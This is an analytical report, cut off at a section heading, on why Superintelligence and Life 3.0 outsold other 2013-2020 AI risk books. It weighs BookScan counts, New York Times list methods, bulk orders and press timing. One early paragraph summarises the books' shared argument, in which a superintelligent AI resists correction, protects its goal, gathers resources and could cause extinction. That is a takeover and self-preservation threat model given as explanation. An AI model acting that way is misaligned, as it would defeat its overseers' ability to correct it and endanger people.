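# Why some AI risk books of 2013–2020 found a mass readership and others did not

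## The books compared and how readership is measured

Between 2013 and 2020, more than a dozen nonfiction books for general readers argued that highly capable artificial intelligence could endanger humanity. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *Life 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark, became far better known than the rest, and both reached *New York Times* bestseller lists. Most of the others sold modestly, although they made much the same case. The usual explanations for the gap are the publisher, the author's standing, famous endorsers, timing and tone.

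The events of August 2014 make it hard to settle on any one explanation. On August 3 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told his Twitter followers that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was "worth reading" (Pasick, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, 2014). Within days, The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* reported that he had also recommended *Our Final Invention* (2013), by the documentary filmmaker James Barrat. The two books gave the same warning and had the same celebrity's endorsement, but only Bostrom's became famous. Barrat's had been on sale for ten months by that August and Bostrom's for one, which may matter, but so may half a dozen other differences.

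### The argument the books share

Engineers may one day build an AI that matches humans at most mental work, including designing AI. Such a system could improve itself, or build better successors, until it reached superintelligence, meaning it far surpassed humans in nearly every field of thought. A review of Barrat and Bostrom from Air University Press described the same step, in which a human-level intelligence with plenty of computing power would soon bootstrap itself past its makers. Nobody knows how to state human values precisely enough to give them to a machine, so the system's goal would probably differ from what its makers wanted. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, protects that goal from revision and gathers resources. Bostrom's example is a machine built only to settle the Riemann hypothesis, then an open question in mathematics, which turns the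 Earth into computing hardware to do so. The danger requires no malice, only a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal. Since such a system would resist correction, humans have to solve the problem of control before they build it. If they fail, the authors argue, the result could be human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Philosophers call a danger of that size an existential risk.

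### Which books count

This report compares thirteen AI risk books, defined as nonfiction books for general readers, first published in English between 2013 and 2020, with the dangers of highly capable AI as a main subject. The definition excludes novels, textbooks and books that treat AI chiefly as a threat to wages or privacy. It ignores sales because a sample of only successful books would show that such books have famous endorsers, but not how many unsuccessful books had them too. The sample may still have missed books that received almost no attention.

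| Book | Author or editor | Publisher | First published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Final Invention* | James Barrat, documentary filmmaker | Thomas Dunne Books, St. Martin's Press | October 2013 |
| *Smarter Than Us* | Stuart Armstrong, researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | February 2014 |
| *Superintelligence* | Nick Bostrom, philosopher | Oxford University Press | July 2014 (UK), September 2014 (US) |
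| *The Technological Singularity* | Murray Shanahan, roboticist at Imperial College London | MIT Press | August 2015 |
| *Artificial Superintelligence* | Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | CRC Press | 2015 |
| *Surviving AI* | Calum Chace, writer and speaker | Three Cs, his own label | 2015 |
| *Life 3.0* | Max Tegmark, physicist at MIT | Knopf (US), Allen Lane (UK) | August 2017 |
| *Architects of Intelligence* | Martin Ford, writer on automation | Packt | November 2018 |
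| *Possible Minds* | John Brockman, literary agent | Penguin Press | February 2019 |
| *The AI Does Not Hate You* | Tom Chivers, science journalist | Weidenfeld & Nicolson | June 2019 |
| *Human Compatible* | Stuart Russell, computer scientist at Berkeley | Viking | October 2019 |
| *The Precipice* | Toby Ord, philosopher | Bloomsbury (UK), Hachette (US) | March 2020 |
| *The Alignment Problem* | Brian Christian, science writer | Norton | October 2020 |

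Four of these books fit the rule only loosely. *The Precipice* covers existential risks from asteroids to engineered plagues, and AI fills only part of it, though Ord ranks AI as the largest risk. *The Alignment Problem* devotes much of its length to systems already in use, such as software that scores defendants for risk of reoffending. *Architects of Intelligence* is a set of interviews and *Possible Minds* a set of essays, and some contributors to both reject the warning outright. A strict reader could exclude all four without losing the central contrast, which depends on *Superintelligence* and *Life 3.0*.

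Most of the thirteen are trade books, meaning books sold to the general public through bookstores and online retailers. Yampolskiy's and Armstrong's are borderline cases, the first because it comes from a technical publisher and the second because it is a short book that a research institute published itself. The third column often lists imprints, which are publishing lines inside a larger company. Knopf, Viking and Penguin Press, for example, all belong to Penguin Random House. A small first printing, the number of copies printed before publication, suggests that the imprint expects low sales. It can also limit sales, because a book that suddenly becomes popular may be out of stock for weeks while more copies are printed.

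The comparison group is four books from the same years that dealt with AI but focused on jobs or the human future, treating extinction as a side issue at most. They are *The Second Machine Age* by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee (Norton, 2014), *Rise of the Robots* by Martin Ford (Basic Books, 2015), *Homo Deus* by Yuval Noah Harari (Harvill Secker, 2016, in English) and *AI Superpowers* by Kai-Fu Lee (Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, 2018). If these books did well without focusing on extinction, public interest in AI may explain the readership of the AI risk books better than anything particular to them. Ford appears in both groups, which allows a comparison of one author's books on two subjects from two publishers.

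### What BookScan counts

No country has a complete count of book sales. Michigan Public's *What Bestseller Lists Really Tell Us About A Book's Popularity* (2019) asked several publishers about sales and found that even they work from partial numbers. Some copies reach independent stores through distributors, and some of those stores never report their sales. Dennis Johnson, co-founder of the small press Melville House, said he knows for sure only how many books have left his warehouse.

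BookScan comes nearest to a full count. It collects checkout data on printed books from participating retailers, and publishers and agents pay to see the results. Cader (2023), in *PM Tips*, lists Amazon, Barnes & Noble, Books-a-Million, Costco, Target, Walmart and more than 800 independent stores among those retailers, and puts the coverage at about 85 percent of US trade print sales. The service has changed owners, so older articles call it Nielsen BookScan, later ones NPD BookScan, and current ones Circana BookScan.

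BookScan's gaps are large and affect some books more than others. Jane Friedman's *James Patterson Lashes Out at the New York Times Bestseller List* points out that BookScan records only print copies sold through retail. Its figures therefore omit e-books, audiobooks, and copies that libraries and schools buy through their own suppliers, and the American figures also omit copies sold abroad. Friedman's *BookScan Gets an Upgrade* names museum shops, dollar stores and comic book stores among the outlets that the service hoped to add. Dividing by 0.85 to correct for the missing 15 percent, which turns 10,000 recorded copies into about 11,800, is reasonable for the trade as a whole but can be badly off for a single title. BookScan misses a far larger share of sales for an author who lectures for a living and sells books at every talk than for one whose readers all use Amazon.

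Standard subscriptions to the sales data also start at four figures a year, and the public sees only a small part of the data, chiefly the top 25 lists that *Publishers Weekly* prints each week. Its hardcover nonfiction list covers recent titles, which the trade calls the frontlist. *Publishers Weekly*'s *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2022) shows that the book in 25th place sold 2,161 copies in the week to August 27, 2022. The same list for a week in September 2017 shows 4,133 copies for 25th place and does not include *Life 3.0*, which was then a month old. A book could therefore sell 2,000 copies a week, or 100,000 a year, and never appear, so absence from the published rankings is weak evidence of failure.

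### Publishers' "copies sold"

A publisher has the best data on its own book but also the strongest motive to overstate sales. "Copies sold" has no fixed meaning. It may combine hardcovers, paperbacks, e-books and audiobooks, and include sales by foreign publishers that bought the translation rights. It may also count copies shipped to stores, which can usually return unsold ones. "Copies in print" is even looser, since it includes copies still in the warehouse. A publisher could truthfully announce 200,000 copies sold worldwide for a book for which BookScan records 60,000.

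Publishers' sales claims include direct sales, which every public ranking misses. When a hospital or a company orders 500 copies straight from the publisher, no store records the sale. A publisher's figure is most useful when it comes with a date, a territory and a list of formats. Without those, it is an upper bound, and readers cannot tell how far it exceeds actual sales.

### How the *New York Times* compiles its lists

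The weekly ranking of hardcover nonfiction is the *Times* bestseller list that matters most to publishers. In a statement that *Esquire* quoted and beSpacific excerpted, the paper says it draws on sales of millions of titles from tens of thousands of storefronts and online retailers, counted each week from Sunday to Saturday. It keeps the names of the stores secret so that nobody can pressure them or buy books there to influence the list. Patrick Healy, the paper's standards editor, told Horowitz-Ghazi (2026), in *Here's how the NYT crafts bestseller lists*, that the data cover the majority of book sales in the country and that the lists should reflect "organic demand". Analysts at the paper adjust the raw numbers using a method it does not disclose.

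The adjustment is considerable. In the week to August 20, 2022, Peggy Rowe's humorous memoir *Vacuuming in the Nude* sold almost 15,000 copies by BookScan's count, according to Publishers Weekly's *Print Sales Fell 3.7% in Mid-August* (2022), and led the magazine's hardcover ranking. The *Times* ranked it 11th for the same week, according to LibraryAware's *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2022). The *Times* ranked David Maraniss's biography of the athlete Jim Thorpe second, although it was tenth at Publishers Weekly and had sold about 10,500 copies in its first two weeks combined. A mismatch of this kind prompted the novelist James Patterson to complain publicly that the process lacked statistical rigor. Jane Friedman, who writes about the book business, treats it as common knowledge in the trade that the *Times* curates its list.

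A place on the weekly list is also a poor measure of how many copies a book sold. Between 2008 and 2016, a book could make the list in mid-August with anywhere from about 1,000 to 10,000 sales in a week. Most hardcovers that made the list in those years sold between 10,000 and 100,000 copies in their first year, but George W. Bush's memoir *Decision Points* sold more than a million, and one memoir by a lesser-known writer sold fewer than 5,000. About a quarter of the nonfiction titles stayed on the list for only one week. The sales needed also depend on the season. *Grain Brain*, a diet book of 2013, had its best sales in December but still dropped off the list because other books were selling even better. An AI risk book published in August could therefore make the list with sales that would not be enough in November.

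A book can hold different ranks on different bestseller lists at the same time. The forum post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* recorded that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 warning about AI, ranked seventh on the combined print and e-book list and eighth on the hardcover list.

The *New York Times* also has monthly lists for subjects such as science and business, where a new title does not have to outsell celebrity memoirs to appear. A reprint called *New York Times October Business Best Sellers* (2014) has *Zero to One*, by the investor Peter Thiel with Blake Masters, in first place and Naomi Klein's *This Changes Everything*, a polemic about capitalism and the climate, in third. It also includes the paperback of *Outliers*, from 2008, and *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, from 2011. So a monthly list mixes old books with new ones and paperbacks with hardcovers, and the business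 category is broad enough that *Life 3.0* could count. These lists do show demand within a field, but the phrase "*New York Times* bestseller" covers both 17th place in science for a month and seventh in all hardcover nonfiction for a week, which are different achievements.

Quartz reported that Nielsen and the *Times* also leave out self-published books. It gave the example of a cookbook from the media company BuzzFeed, which sold about 100,000 copies in two months without appearing on any list. Chace published *Surviving AI* under his own label, so its absence from the rankings is weak evidence that it sold poorly.

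### Ratings, libraries and translations

Where sales figures are missing, the number of ratings on Goodreads can serve as a substitute. Members of the Amazon-owned website rate books from one to five stars, and the number of ratings is public, free and comparable across titles. It covers all editions and formats, including the audiobooks and library copies that BookScan leaves out. But Goodreads members are volunteers, they skew toward readers of English, and nobody checks that they have read the book. Ratings also accumulate over time, and *Our Final Invention* has had seven more years to gather them than *The Alignment Problem*, so a fair comparison has to allow for age. Even between books of similar date, a difference of 20 percent is noise, though a tenfold difference is informative.

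Library catalogs such as WorldCat show how many libraries hold a title. That number reflects librarians' decisions, which are based on reviews, patrons' requests and standing orders with particular publishers. Books from university presses do well on this measure. A library with one copy that nobody borrows counts the same as a library with ten copies and a waiting list.

The number of translations shows how many foreign publishers thought a book was worth paying to translate. Translations tend to follow success at home because foreign publishers look at the American lists before bidding, so they partly repeat what those lists already show. A long list of languages doesn't show how well the book sold in any of them. The three counts are still useful together because they go wrong for different reasons. A book that scores high on all of them, and on BookScan, almost certainly found a large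 audience.

### Buying and reading

Nearly all the measures above count purchases, and as Michigan Public remarks, a purchased book may sit unread on a shelf. The difference between buying and reading matters a good deal for *Superintelligence*, a dense book by a philosopher that many people bought after a famous businessman mentioned it. Some owners finished it, others read the opening chapters, and a few presumably bought it for display.

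One copy can also have many readers. Libraries lend books, friends pass them on, and a teacher who assigns a chapter may reach a class of 40 with a single purchase. Interviews and reviews carry the argument to people who never see the book. Goodreads ratings are flawed but probably come closest to measuring readership, since most people who rate a book have at least started it. Sales are a better guide to how widely a publisher and its allies managed to distribute a book. A book can sell widely and still have few readers, and the available numbers can't rule that out for any title in the table.

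### Bulk orders

A bulk order is a purchase of many copies by one buyer, such as a company, an event or a campaign. Its effect on a bestseller list depends on where it is placed. An order placed directly with the publisher bypasses stores and does not affect the lists, but an order through the bulk-buying arm of a large bookseller is reported. In 1995 it emerged that Michael Treacy and Fred Wiersema had hired a firm to buy many copies of their business book, *The Discipline of Market Leaders*, which had made the list. That same year, according to Horowitz-Ghazi, the *Times* began to print a dagger (†) beside titles with bulk sales. Thiel's *Zero to One* has a dagger on the monthly business list for October 2014.

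The dagger does not show how many copies were bought, who bought them, or whether the buyer was a reading group or someone trying to push the book up the list. The absence of a dagger is also weak evidence that there were no bulk sales. Johnson told Michigan Public that a hired service can call a reporting store in Atlanta to order 36 copies and another in Miami to order 21, so that neither order looks like a bulk sale.

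A bulk order distorts a book's ranking more when its other sales are low. The Republican National Committee spent $94,800 at Books-a-Million on *Triggered*, the 2019 book by Donald Trump Jr., probably enough for around 4,000 copies. BookScan recorded 71,000 sales in the first week, and publishers thought the book would have made the bestseller list without the order. A serious book about the future might sell a tenth as many copies in a good week, so an extra 4,000 could determine whether it made the list.

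*What We Owe the Future* (2022), by the philosopher William MacAskill, was such a book. It falls outside the sample because it came out too late and AI is only one of its subjects, but its supporters discussed the orders in public, which is rare. MacAskill helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Before publication, the launch campaign urged members to pre-order because pre-orders count toward first-week sales. It emphasized "organic" sales, meaning orders of 20 copies or fewer from individual accounts. The *Times* ranked the book seventh in hardcover nonfiction on September 4, 2022, with a dagger.

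Members of the movement then asked online how much of the ranking came from organizations that buy such books to give away. Someone from the campaign replied in a comment that also appears on the forum page *Order the recent TIME Magazine issue about effective altruism*. The commenter explained that MacAskill was appearing at events that involved large purchases for the audience, and that university groups had placed bulk orders for their autumn reading groups. The campaign had wanted those orders early to persuade the publisher to increase the first printing, which it had planned at the usual size for a philosophy book. The commenter added that bulk purchases made up a minority of sales. Another member reasonably asked whether "minority" meant just under half, 10 percent, or 1 percent.

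Publishers Weekly, using BookScan figures, ranked MacAskill's book 18th for the week to August 27, with 2,597 copies sold that week and 14,013 in all. The other 11,416 copies had therefore sold by the end of the launch week. Yet the magazine had left the book out of its top 25 for the launch week, when a title with about 7,800 copies came fourth. The *Times* placed the book one rank below Rinker Buck's *Life on the Mississippi*, which had sold about 6,900 copies over two weeks. Both results would make sense if the compilers had excluded several thousand of the 11,416 copies as bulk sales. Late reporting by a retailer could also explain the book's absence from the magazine's list, so this inference is only plausible.

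The bulk copies are still some evidence of readership. A student who gets a free copy for a weekly discussion group is perhaps more likely to read it than someone who receives it for Christmas. But those copies show the reach of an organized movement rather than the book's appeal to people outside it. Effective altruists also promoted several of the AI risk books.

### Checking the words "*New York Times* bestseller" on a cover

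Publishers use the phrase for any book that has appeared even once on any of the paper's lists. Checking what it means for a particular title takes a few minutes.

1. Note the exact wording and the date of publication. "Instant", as in the sales copy at Books N Things Warehouse's *What We Owe the Future*, normally means that the book made a list on its first week of sales. The unadorned "A New York Times bestseller", which Complete Book's *Superintelligence* carries, could refer to any list in any month.
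2. Look at the weekly hardcover list, and allow for the delay. The list dated September 4, 2022, ranked sales up to August 20, so a book's first week shows up nearly three weeks after publication. For books up to early 2016, Yucesoy, Wang and colleagues, in *Success in Books*, offer a searchable chart of the weekly placings. The unofficial archive The Bestseller Observatory's *The Second Machine Age* gives that book a peak of ninth and a stay of two weeks.
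3. If the title is not there, try the combined print and e-book list, the paperback list and the monthly subject lists. *Superintelligence* was 17th on the science list for August 2014, and that placing alone is enough to justify the wording.
4. Write down the list, the best rank and the number of weeks, and look for a dagger on the newspaper's own page. Reprints can drop it: the one from LibraryAware shows MacAskill's book in seventh place with no mark at all.
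5. Search *Publishers Weekly* for the same week. If the book is in the top 25 there, the entry gives a number of copies, which the *Times* never prints.

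## Which books sold, made bestseller lists and drew press

The evidence of a large audience is clearest for *Superintelligence* and *Life 3.0*, though it comes from sales for the first and list placings for the second. Bostrom's book sold more than 250,000 copies worldwide by the end of 2020, but its only documented place on a *New York Times* list is 17th among science books for a single month. Tegmark's book spent two weeks on the weekly nonfiction list, which is much harder to reach. Its British publisher advertises it as an international bestseller without giving a sales figure.

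The table sets out the record. A dash marks an unknown, not a zero.

| Book | Lists, sales, translations | Press and prizes | Readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | 17th on the monthly science list, August 2014; over 250,000 copies worldwide by the end of 2020; 31 languages | Reviews in the *Financial Times*, *Guardian*, *Economist*, *Telegraph* and *New York Review of Books*; *New Yorker* profile; BBC interview | Wide |
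| *Life 3.0* | 11th and 15th on the weekly nonfiction list, September 2017; 8th in print and e-book combined; 10th in business | Reviews in the *Wall Street Journal*, *Guardian*, *Telegraph*, *Nature* and *Science*; profile in the London *Times* | Wide |
| *Human Compatible* | — | Reviews in the *Guardian*, *Financial Times*, *Wall Street Journal* and *Nature* | Moderate |
| *The Precipice* | — | *New Yorker* article on Ord and the book, 2020 | Moderate |
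| *The Alignment Problem* | — | US National Academies award for science communication, 2022 | Moderate |
| *Our Final Invention* | — | Essay on the *New Yorker*'s website, 2013 | Moderate, borderline |
| *Architects of Intelligence* | — | *Financial Times* books of the year, 2018 | Small, borderline |
| *Smarter Than Us*, *The Technological Singularity*, *Artificial Superintelligence*, *Surviving AI*, *Possible Minds*, *The AI Does Not Hate You* | — | — | Small, provisional |

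### *Superintelligence*: large sales, a minor list

The sales total comes from *AI*, a case study the University of Oxford submitted to the national exercise that grades British research and helps decide its public funding. The university owns Oxford University Press, so it could check the publisher's records, but it also stood to gain from a large number. The case study gives no breakdown by country or format, and the total may well include e-books, audiobooks and foreign editions. If the 31 translations sold an average of 3,000 copies each, for instance, they would account for 93,000 of the 250,000. The figure is best treated as a credible upper estimate of worldwide sales, and it can't be compared directly with a BookScan count.

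The university also credits the book with reaching more than seven million people, but this figure is much less reliable. The case study reports that, as of October 2020, Bostrom's TED talk had over 4.8 million views on TED's own site and over 2.2 million on YouTube, which together make seven million. Some people watched twice, others presumably stopped after a minute, and few of them may ever have opened the book.

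Sales of 250,000 copies over the six and a half years between British publication and the end of 2020 average about 740 a week, across all countries and formats. Actual sales were surely less even, but the average shows how a book can sell that many copies without ever making a weekly bestseller list, since making the list depends on selling many copies within a few days.

American sales of Bostrom's book were probably low in the week of publication. In Publishers Weekly's (2014) list of BookScan counts for the first week of September, when the US edition came out, Malcolm Gladwell's *David and Goliath* was 25th and last with 2,210 copies. Bostrom's book is not on the list, so it sold fewer print copies than that if the compilers counted it as general nonfiction. They may not have, because Bulk Bookstore's *Superintelligence (Paths, Dangers, Strategies)* gives the hardcover's audience as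 "Professional and scholarly". Bulk Bookstore lists the paperback of May 2016 under "General/trade".

It is unclear whether the book reached the weekly *Times* list at some other point. The University of Oxford calls it a *New York Times* bestseller in the first sentence of its case study, but doesn't mention which list. A place on the weekly list in August 2014 would have taken something over 2,000 sales, which is a lot for a book whose American edition had not officially appeared. The New York Times (2014) ranked *Think Like a Freak*, by the economist Steven Levitt and the journalist Stephen Dubner, 14th on the list dated August 24, and BookScan still recorded 2,285 sales of that book in the first week of September.

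The August date of the science placing is probably correct, even though the US edition came out in September. Stores often sell copies before a book's official publication date. Randall Munroe's *What If?*, which came out in the same week as Bostrom's US edition, had already sold 563 copies by BookScan's count before that week began. American readers could also order the British edition, on sale since July, and the news coverage of Musk's tweet gave them a reason not to wait. How many copies sold each way is unknown, but a few hundred early copies a week might have been enough for 17th place on a monthly science list.

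Oxford University Press' *Annual Report of the Delegates of the University Press 2014/15* put Bostrom's book first among the year's "conspicuous publishing successes", ahead of Marina Warner's history of the fairy tale and James McPherson's book on the Civil War. This was high praise from a press that had published nearly 5,800 academic titles and journals in 2014. But the report cites the book's "global impact" and the international debate it inspired, and gives no sales figure for it. The same report says that a new textbook on European Union law sold nearly 3,000 copies, 63 percent over target, which implies a target of about 1,800. With targets that low, the press would have seen even modest sales by trade standards as a major success.

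### *Life 3.0*: two weeks on the main list

*Life 3.0* entered the weekly list of September 17, 2017, in 11th place, based on sales in the week ending September 2, according to LibraryAware. It fell to 15th, the last place on the list, a week later, and The Bestseller Observatory records no further appearances.

The hardcover ranking probably understates the book's popularity. In its first week, the book ranked eighth on the combined print and e-book list, according to Holman's *New York Times Bestsellers from Penguin Random House* (2017). That put it ahead of two of the publisher's other titles, Ta-Nehisi Coates's *Between the World and Me* and Sheryl Sandberg's *Option B*, which had both outranked it on the hardcover list. The audiobook ranked 16th on Apple's American chart of novels and nonfiction for September 3, according to Publishers Weekly's *iBooks US Bestseller List* (2017).

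*Life 3.0* sold relatively less well at independent bookstores. The American Booksellers Association (2017) ranked it 34th among nonfiction titles at its members' stores in the week ending September 2. That ranking includes cookbooks and self-help, which the *Times* lists separately, so it is not directly comparable with the book's 11th place on the *Times* list. But Trevor Noah's *Born a Crime* and Paul Kalanithi's *When Breath Becomes Air* both ranked below *Life 3.0* on the *Times* list and above it at the independents. Its readers apparently leaned toward Amazon, chain stores and digital editions.

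### How many copies did 11th place take?

*Publishers Weekly* prints unit counts for other books, which allow a rough estimate of how many copies *Life 3.0* sold. The simplest method is to look up how many copies the books in 11th and 15th place sold that autumn.

| Week | Copies sold by the 11th book | Copies sold by the 15th book |
|---|---|---|
| To September 24, 2017 | 10,523 | 5,571 |
| Two weeks later | 9,678 | 7,801 |
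| First week of September 2014 | 3,374 | 2,908 |
| The same week of 2014, without the kinds of book that the *Times* ranks elsewhere | 2,368 | 2,210 |

The figures from the two autumn weeks of 2017 are almost certainly too high for *Life 3.0*, which charted just before publishers released the big books they hold back for the autumn. By late September, Hillary Clinton's memoir was selling 93,291 copies a week and Bill O'Reilly's *Killing England* 64,723. For the week to September 3, Publishers Weekly (2017) reported no new titles high on the adult nonfiction list.

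The first week of September 2014 is a better match for the season, but *Publishers Weekly* ranks diet books, cookbooks and self-help together with everything else, so the raw figures need a correction. Ten of that week's top 25 look like titles the *Times* would have put on another list or left out, including three cookbooks, a volume of poems and the *Player's Handbook* for Dungeons & Dragons. With those ten removed, the 11th-place book sold 2,368 copies and the 15th sold 2,210. Choosing the ten takes some judgment, but the result has the same top three as the list LibraryAware reprints for that week. About 2,200 copies a week is therefore a reasonable floor.

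If the *Times* ranked *Life 3.0* and *The Vietnam War*, by Geoffrey Ward and Ken Burns, in order of sales, *Life 3.0* sold fewer than 4,200 copies in its second week on the list. It ranked 15th that week, while *The Vietnam War* ranked eighth in its first week. According to Publishers Weekly, *The Vietnam War* had sold 11,682 copies by September 24, including 5,280 in its third week, which leaves 6,402 for the first two. In its second week it was 25th in the magazine's ranking, a position that required 2,210 copies in the quiet week of 2014 and 4,133 in late September 2017. Assuming it sold at least the lower number in its second week, it sold no more than 6,402 − 2,210 = 4,192 copies in its first.

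*Life 3.0* probably sold fewer than 4,200 copies the week before, too. It was then four places below David Grann's *Killers of the Flower Moon*, which was two places below *The Vietnam War* a week later. This estimate assumes that Grann's book sold about the same number of copies in both weeks, which is likely because it had been out since the spring.

This gives a range of roughly 2,200 to 4,200 US print copies a week, or 4,400 to 8,400 for the two weeks on the list. Including sales at retailers that BookScan misses would raise the two-week total to about 5,200 to 9,900. These figures exclude e-books and audiobooks, which may have added substantially to this title's sales.

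The range can't be much narrower, because the *Times* does not rank books strictly by the sales that BookScan records. For that same week, HeraldNet's *This week's best-sellers from Publishers Weekly* (2017) lists Dinesh D'Souza's *The Big Lie* eighth and does not have *The Vietnam War* in the top ten, while the *Times* had *The Vietnam War* eighth and *The Big Lie* 14th. An adjustment that lifted one book several places could have pushed *Life 3.0* down, in which case it may have sold more than 4,200 copies. But it was not in the *Publishers Weekly* top ten either, so a figure like the 10,523 of late September remains very unlikely. The low end of the range is also uncertain, because it assumes that the book trade was about as quiet in early September 2017 as it had been three years before.

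Neither *Life 3.0* nor *Superintelligence* was a blockbuster by the standards of popular science. Neil deGrasse Tyson's *Astrophysics for People in a Hurry* led the *Times* list in both weeks that *Life 3.0* appeared on it. Tyson's book had sold 388,890 print copies in the United States by September 24, 2017, less than five months after publication. *Superintelligence* took more than six years to pass 250,000 copies worldwide in all formats. The two books reached a "mass readership" only in comparison with other books about AI risk or other books by philosophers.

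### Sorting the thirteen

This report classes a book as widely read if it has reported sales of at least 100,000 copies or a place on the general weekly bestseller list. It classes a book as moderately read if it drew attention from major national or international publications or won a major prize. All other books are classed as having a small readership.

*Superintelligence* counts as widely read on sales alone, but *Life 3.0* is a closer call than its fame suggests. Its two weeks on the bestseller list establish only several thousand American sales, and first-year totals for listed hardcovers vary widely. It qualifies because interest in it lasted. Penguin cites it as a book of the year in both the *Telegraph* and the *Times* of London, and Barack Obama named it one of his favorites of 2018, more than a year after it came out. A book that sold 8,000 copies in two weeks and then stopped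 selling would not usually get such lasting attention. A stricter test that required a six-figure sales count would exclude *Life 3.0* until its publishers released one.

The other eleven books can only be ranked by press, prizes and form of publication, so their order is much less certain than the gap between them and the top two. *Human Compatible* and *The Precipice* both had large publishers and serious press attention, so the middle group is the safest place for them, though a solid sales figure could move either book up a group.

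*The Alignment Problem* belongs with them for a slightly different reason. It gained attention slowly, which first-week sales would not have shown. The *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein had Christian on his podcast to discuss the book in 2021, and it received an award from the National Academies two years after publication.

*Our Final Invention* is hard to place. It prompted an essay by the psychologist Gary Marcus on the *New Yorker*'s website in October 2013, and Musk recommended the book the following summer. It is in the middle group because an ordinary trade book with that much attention probably reached more than a specialist readership. It could arguably go in a lower group, since the attention may have produced very few sales.

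*Architects of Intelligence* was one of the *Financial Times*'s books of the year, but its publisher, Packt, specializes in programming manuals. The book consists of interviews with researchers, many of whom were famous only within their field. The remaining six include a short book from a research institute, a technical publisher's title, a self-published book and a volume in a university press series of pocket introductions. Books of these kinds can still reach a large readership. *Possible Minds* and *The AI Does Not Hate You* are the most likely of the six to be in the wrong group, since both came from established trade houses.

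### Press attention is a separate measure

The two leading books have similar review counts. At least six publications with a national or international readership had reviewed *Superintelligence* by October 2014: the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Economist*, the *Telegraph*, the libertarian magazine *Reason* and the *New York Review of Books*. *Life 3.0* had at least six reviews by the end of September 2017, in *Science*, the *Telegraph*, the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Christian Science Monitor*, *Nature* and the *Guardian*. These are minimum counts, and a full search of newspaper archives would raise both. Several of the reviewers also wrote books included in this comparison. Chivers reviewed *Superintelligence* for the *Telegraph*, Russell reviewed *Life 3.0* for *Nature*, and Harari reviewed it for the *Guardian*.

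Press coverage of the books differed much more in timing than in amount. Coverage of *Superintelligence* lasted 16 months. The *Financial Times* and the *Guardian* reviewed it within two weeks of British publication, before Musk had mentioned it, and the *Economist* and the *Telegraph* followed in the second week of August. Bostrom gave his TED talk in March 2015. Many American librarians use *Library Journal* when choosing what to buy, and the bookseller Biblio lists a notice there only in April 2015, seven months after the US edition appeared. The BBC program *HARDtalk* interviewed Bostrom that September, and the *New Yorker* ran its long profile in November. The book was more than a year old by then, and most hardcovers that old get no press.

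Most reviews of *Life 3.0* appeared within about a week of each other. The *Telegraph*, the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Christian Science Monitor* and *Nature* all published theirs between August 27 and August 31. *Science* had run one in early August, which Penguin Random House still quotes to sell the book, and *Library Journal* had reviewed it by mid-September. Large trade publishers want reviews to appear as a book reaches stores, and this timing fits a book that made the weekly list immediately and left it after two weeks.

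The difference in timing partly explains why the two books ranked so differently. Reviews spread over a year bring in buyers a few hundred at a time, which adds up to a large total without a single week of high sales. *Life 3.0* may also have kept selling long after its release, but its launch was strong enough to put it on a bestseller list, and Bostrom's American launch was not.

Press coverage also did not always coincide with high sales. By the first week of September 2014, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been reviewed in four leading British publications and had received an endorsement that made headlines on both sides of the Atlantic. Yet BookScan recorded fewer than 2,210 print sales in the United States that week, assuming it counted the book in the ordinary way. Some keen readers may already have bought copies in August. Harari's review of *Life 3.0* appeared on September 22, 2017,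 near the end of a week in which the book was outside *Publishers Weekly*'s top 25 and so sold fewer than 4,133 copies. A British review was unlikely to raise American sales much in the two days that remained, but it shows that the press was still covering the book after it had left the charts.

The widest gap is between Bostrom's book, which sold 250,000 copies, and his talk, which drew seven million views, or 28 for every copy sold. Most people who encountered his argument in those years probably did so through a video, an interview or an article, and sales figures alone would not count them. The same may be true of Ord and Russell, who both appeared in newspapers and magazines with far more readers than a serious hardcover can expect to reach.

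### The books about jobs and the human future

The four books in the comparison group did at least as well as the leading AI risk books. *The Second Machine Age* spent two weeks on the weekly list in 2014, as *Life 3.0* later did, and peaked two places higher, at ninth. Ford's *Rise of the Robots* won the *Financial Times* and McKinsey Business Book of the Year Award in 2015. Lee's publisher describes *AI Superpowers* as a "*New York Times* bestseller" in its sales copy, which could mean any of the paper's lists.

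Harari's books sold far more copies. Publishers Weekly's *Lessons Learned* (2018) put combined US print sales of *Sapiens* and *Homo Deus* at 581,000 by September 2018. The magazine did not separate the two, and *Sapiens* is a history of the human species with little about AI in it. But if *Homo Deus* accounted for 43 percent of the total, or about 250,000 copies, its US print sales in about a year and a half matched the worldwide sales of *Superintelligence* over six and a half years. If its share was a third, it sold about 194,000.

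Within two weeks of reaching the independent bookstore chart, Tegmark's *Life 3.0* was selling no better in those stores than Harari's *Homo Deus*, even though it was new and had reviews and a prominent endorsement. The *Homo Deus* hardcover had been on sale in the United States for about half a year. In the American Booksellers Association's ranking for the week ending September 2, 2017, *Life 3.0* was 34th and *Homo Deus* was 39th. A week later, *Homo Deus* was 38th and *Life 3.0* was 39th. *Sapiens*, which was older still, was about 20 places above both.

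These results make it hard to argue that the prospect of human extinction sold the leading AI risk books. *The Second Machine Age*, which made a largely optimistic argument about work and wages, was on the same list for the same length of time. The subject doesn't seem to have put readers off either, because *Life 3.0* performed about as well as a successful business book on automation. General interest in AI could explain sales at that level, but not why *Life 3.0* did better than other AI risk books published in the same few years, which had the same public interest to draw on.

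## How much the publisher and the author's reputation mattered

Tegmark and Bostrom each headed an institute before publishing, and their publishers could get books into stores across the English-speaking world. Other authors in the sample had similar advantages but reached fewer readers. Barrat's imprint, like Tegmark's, belonged to a large trade group, and Russell had a longer record in AI research than either Tegmark or Bostrom.

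### What different publishers can supply

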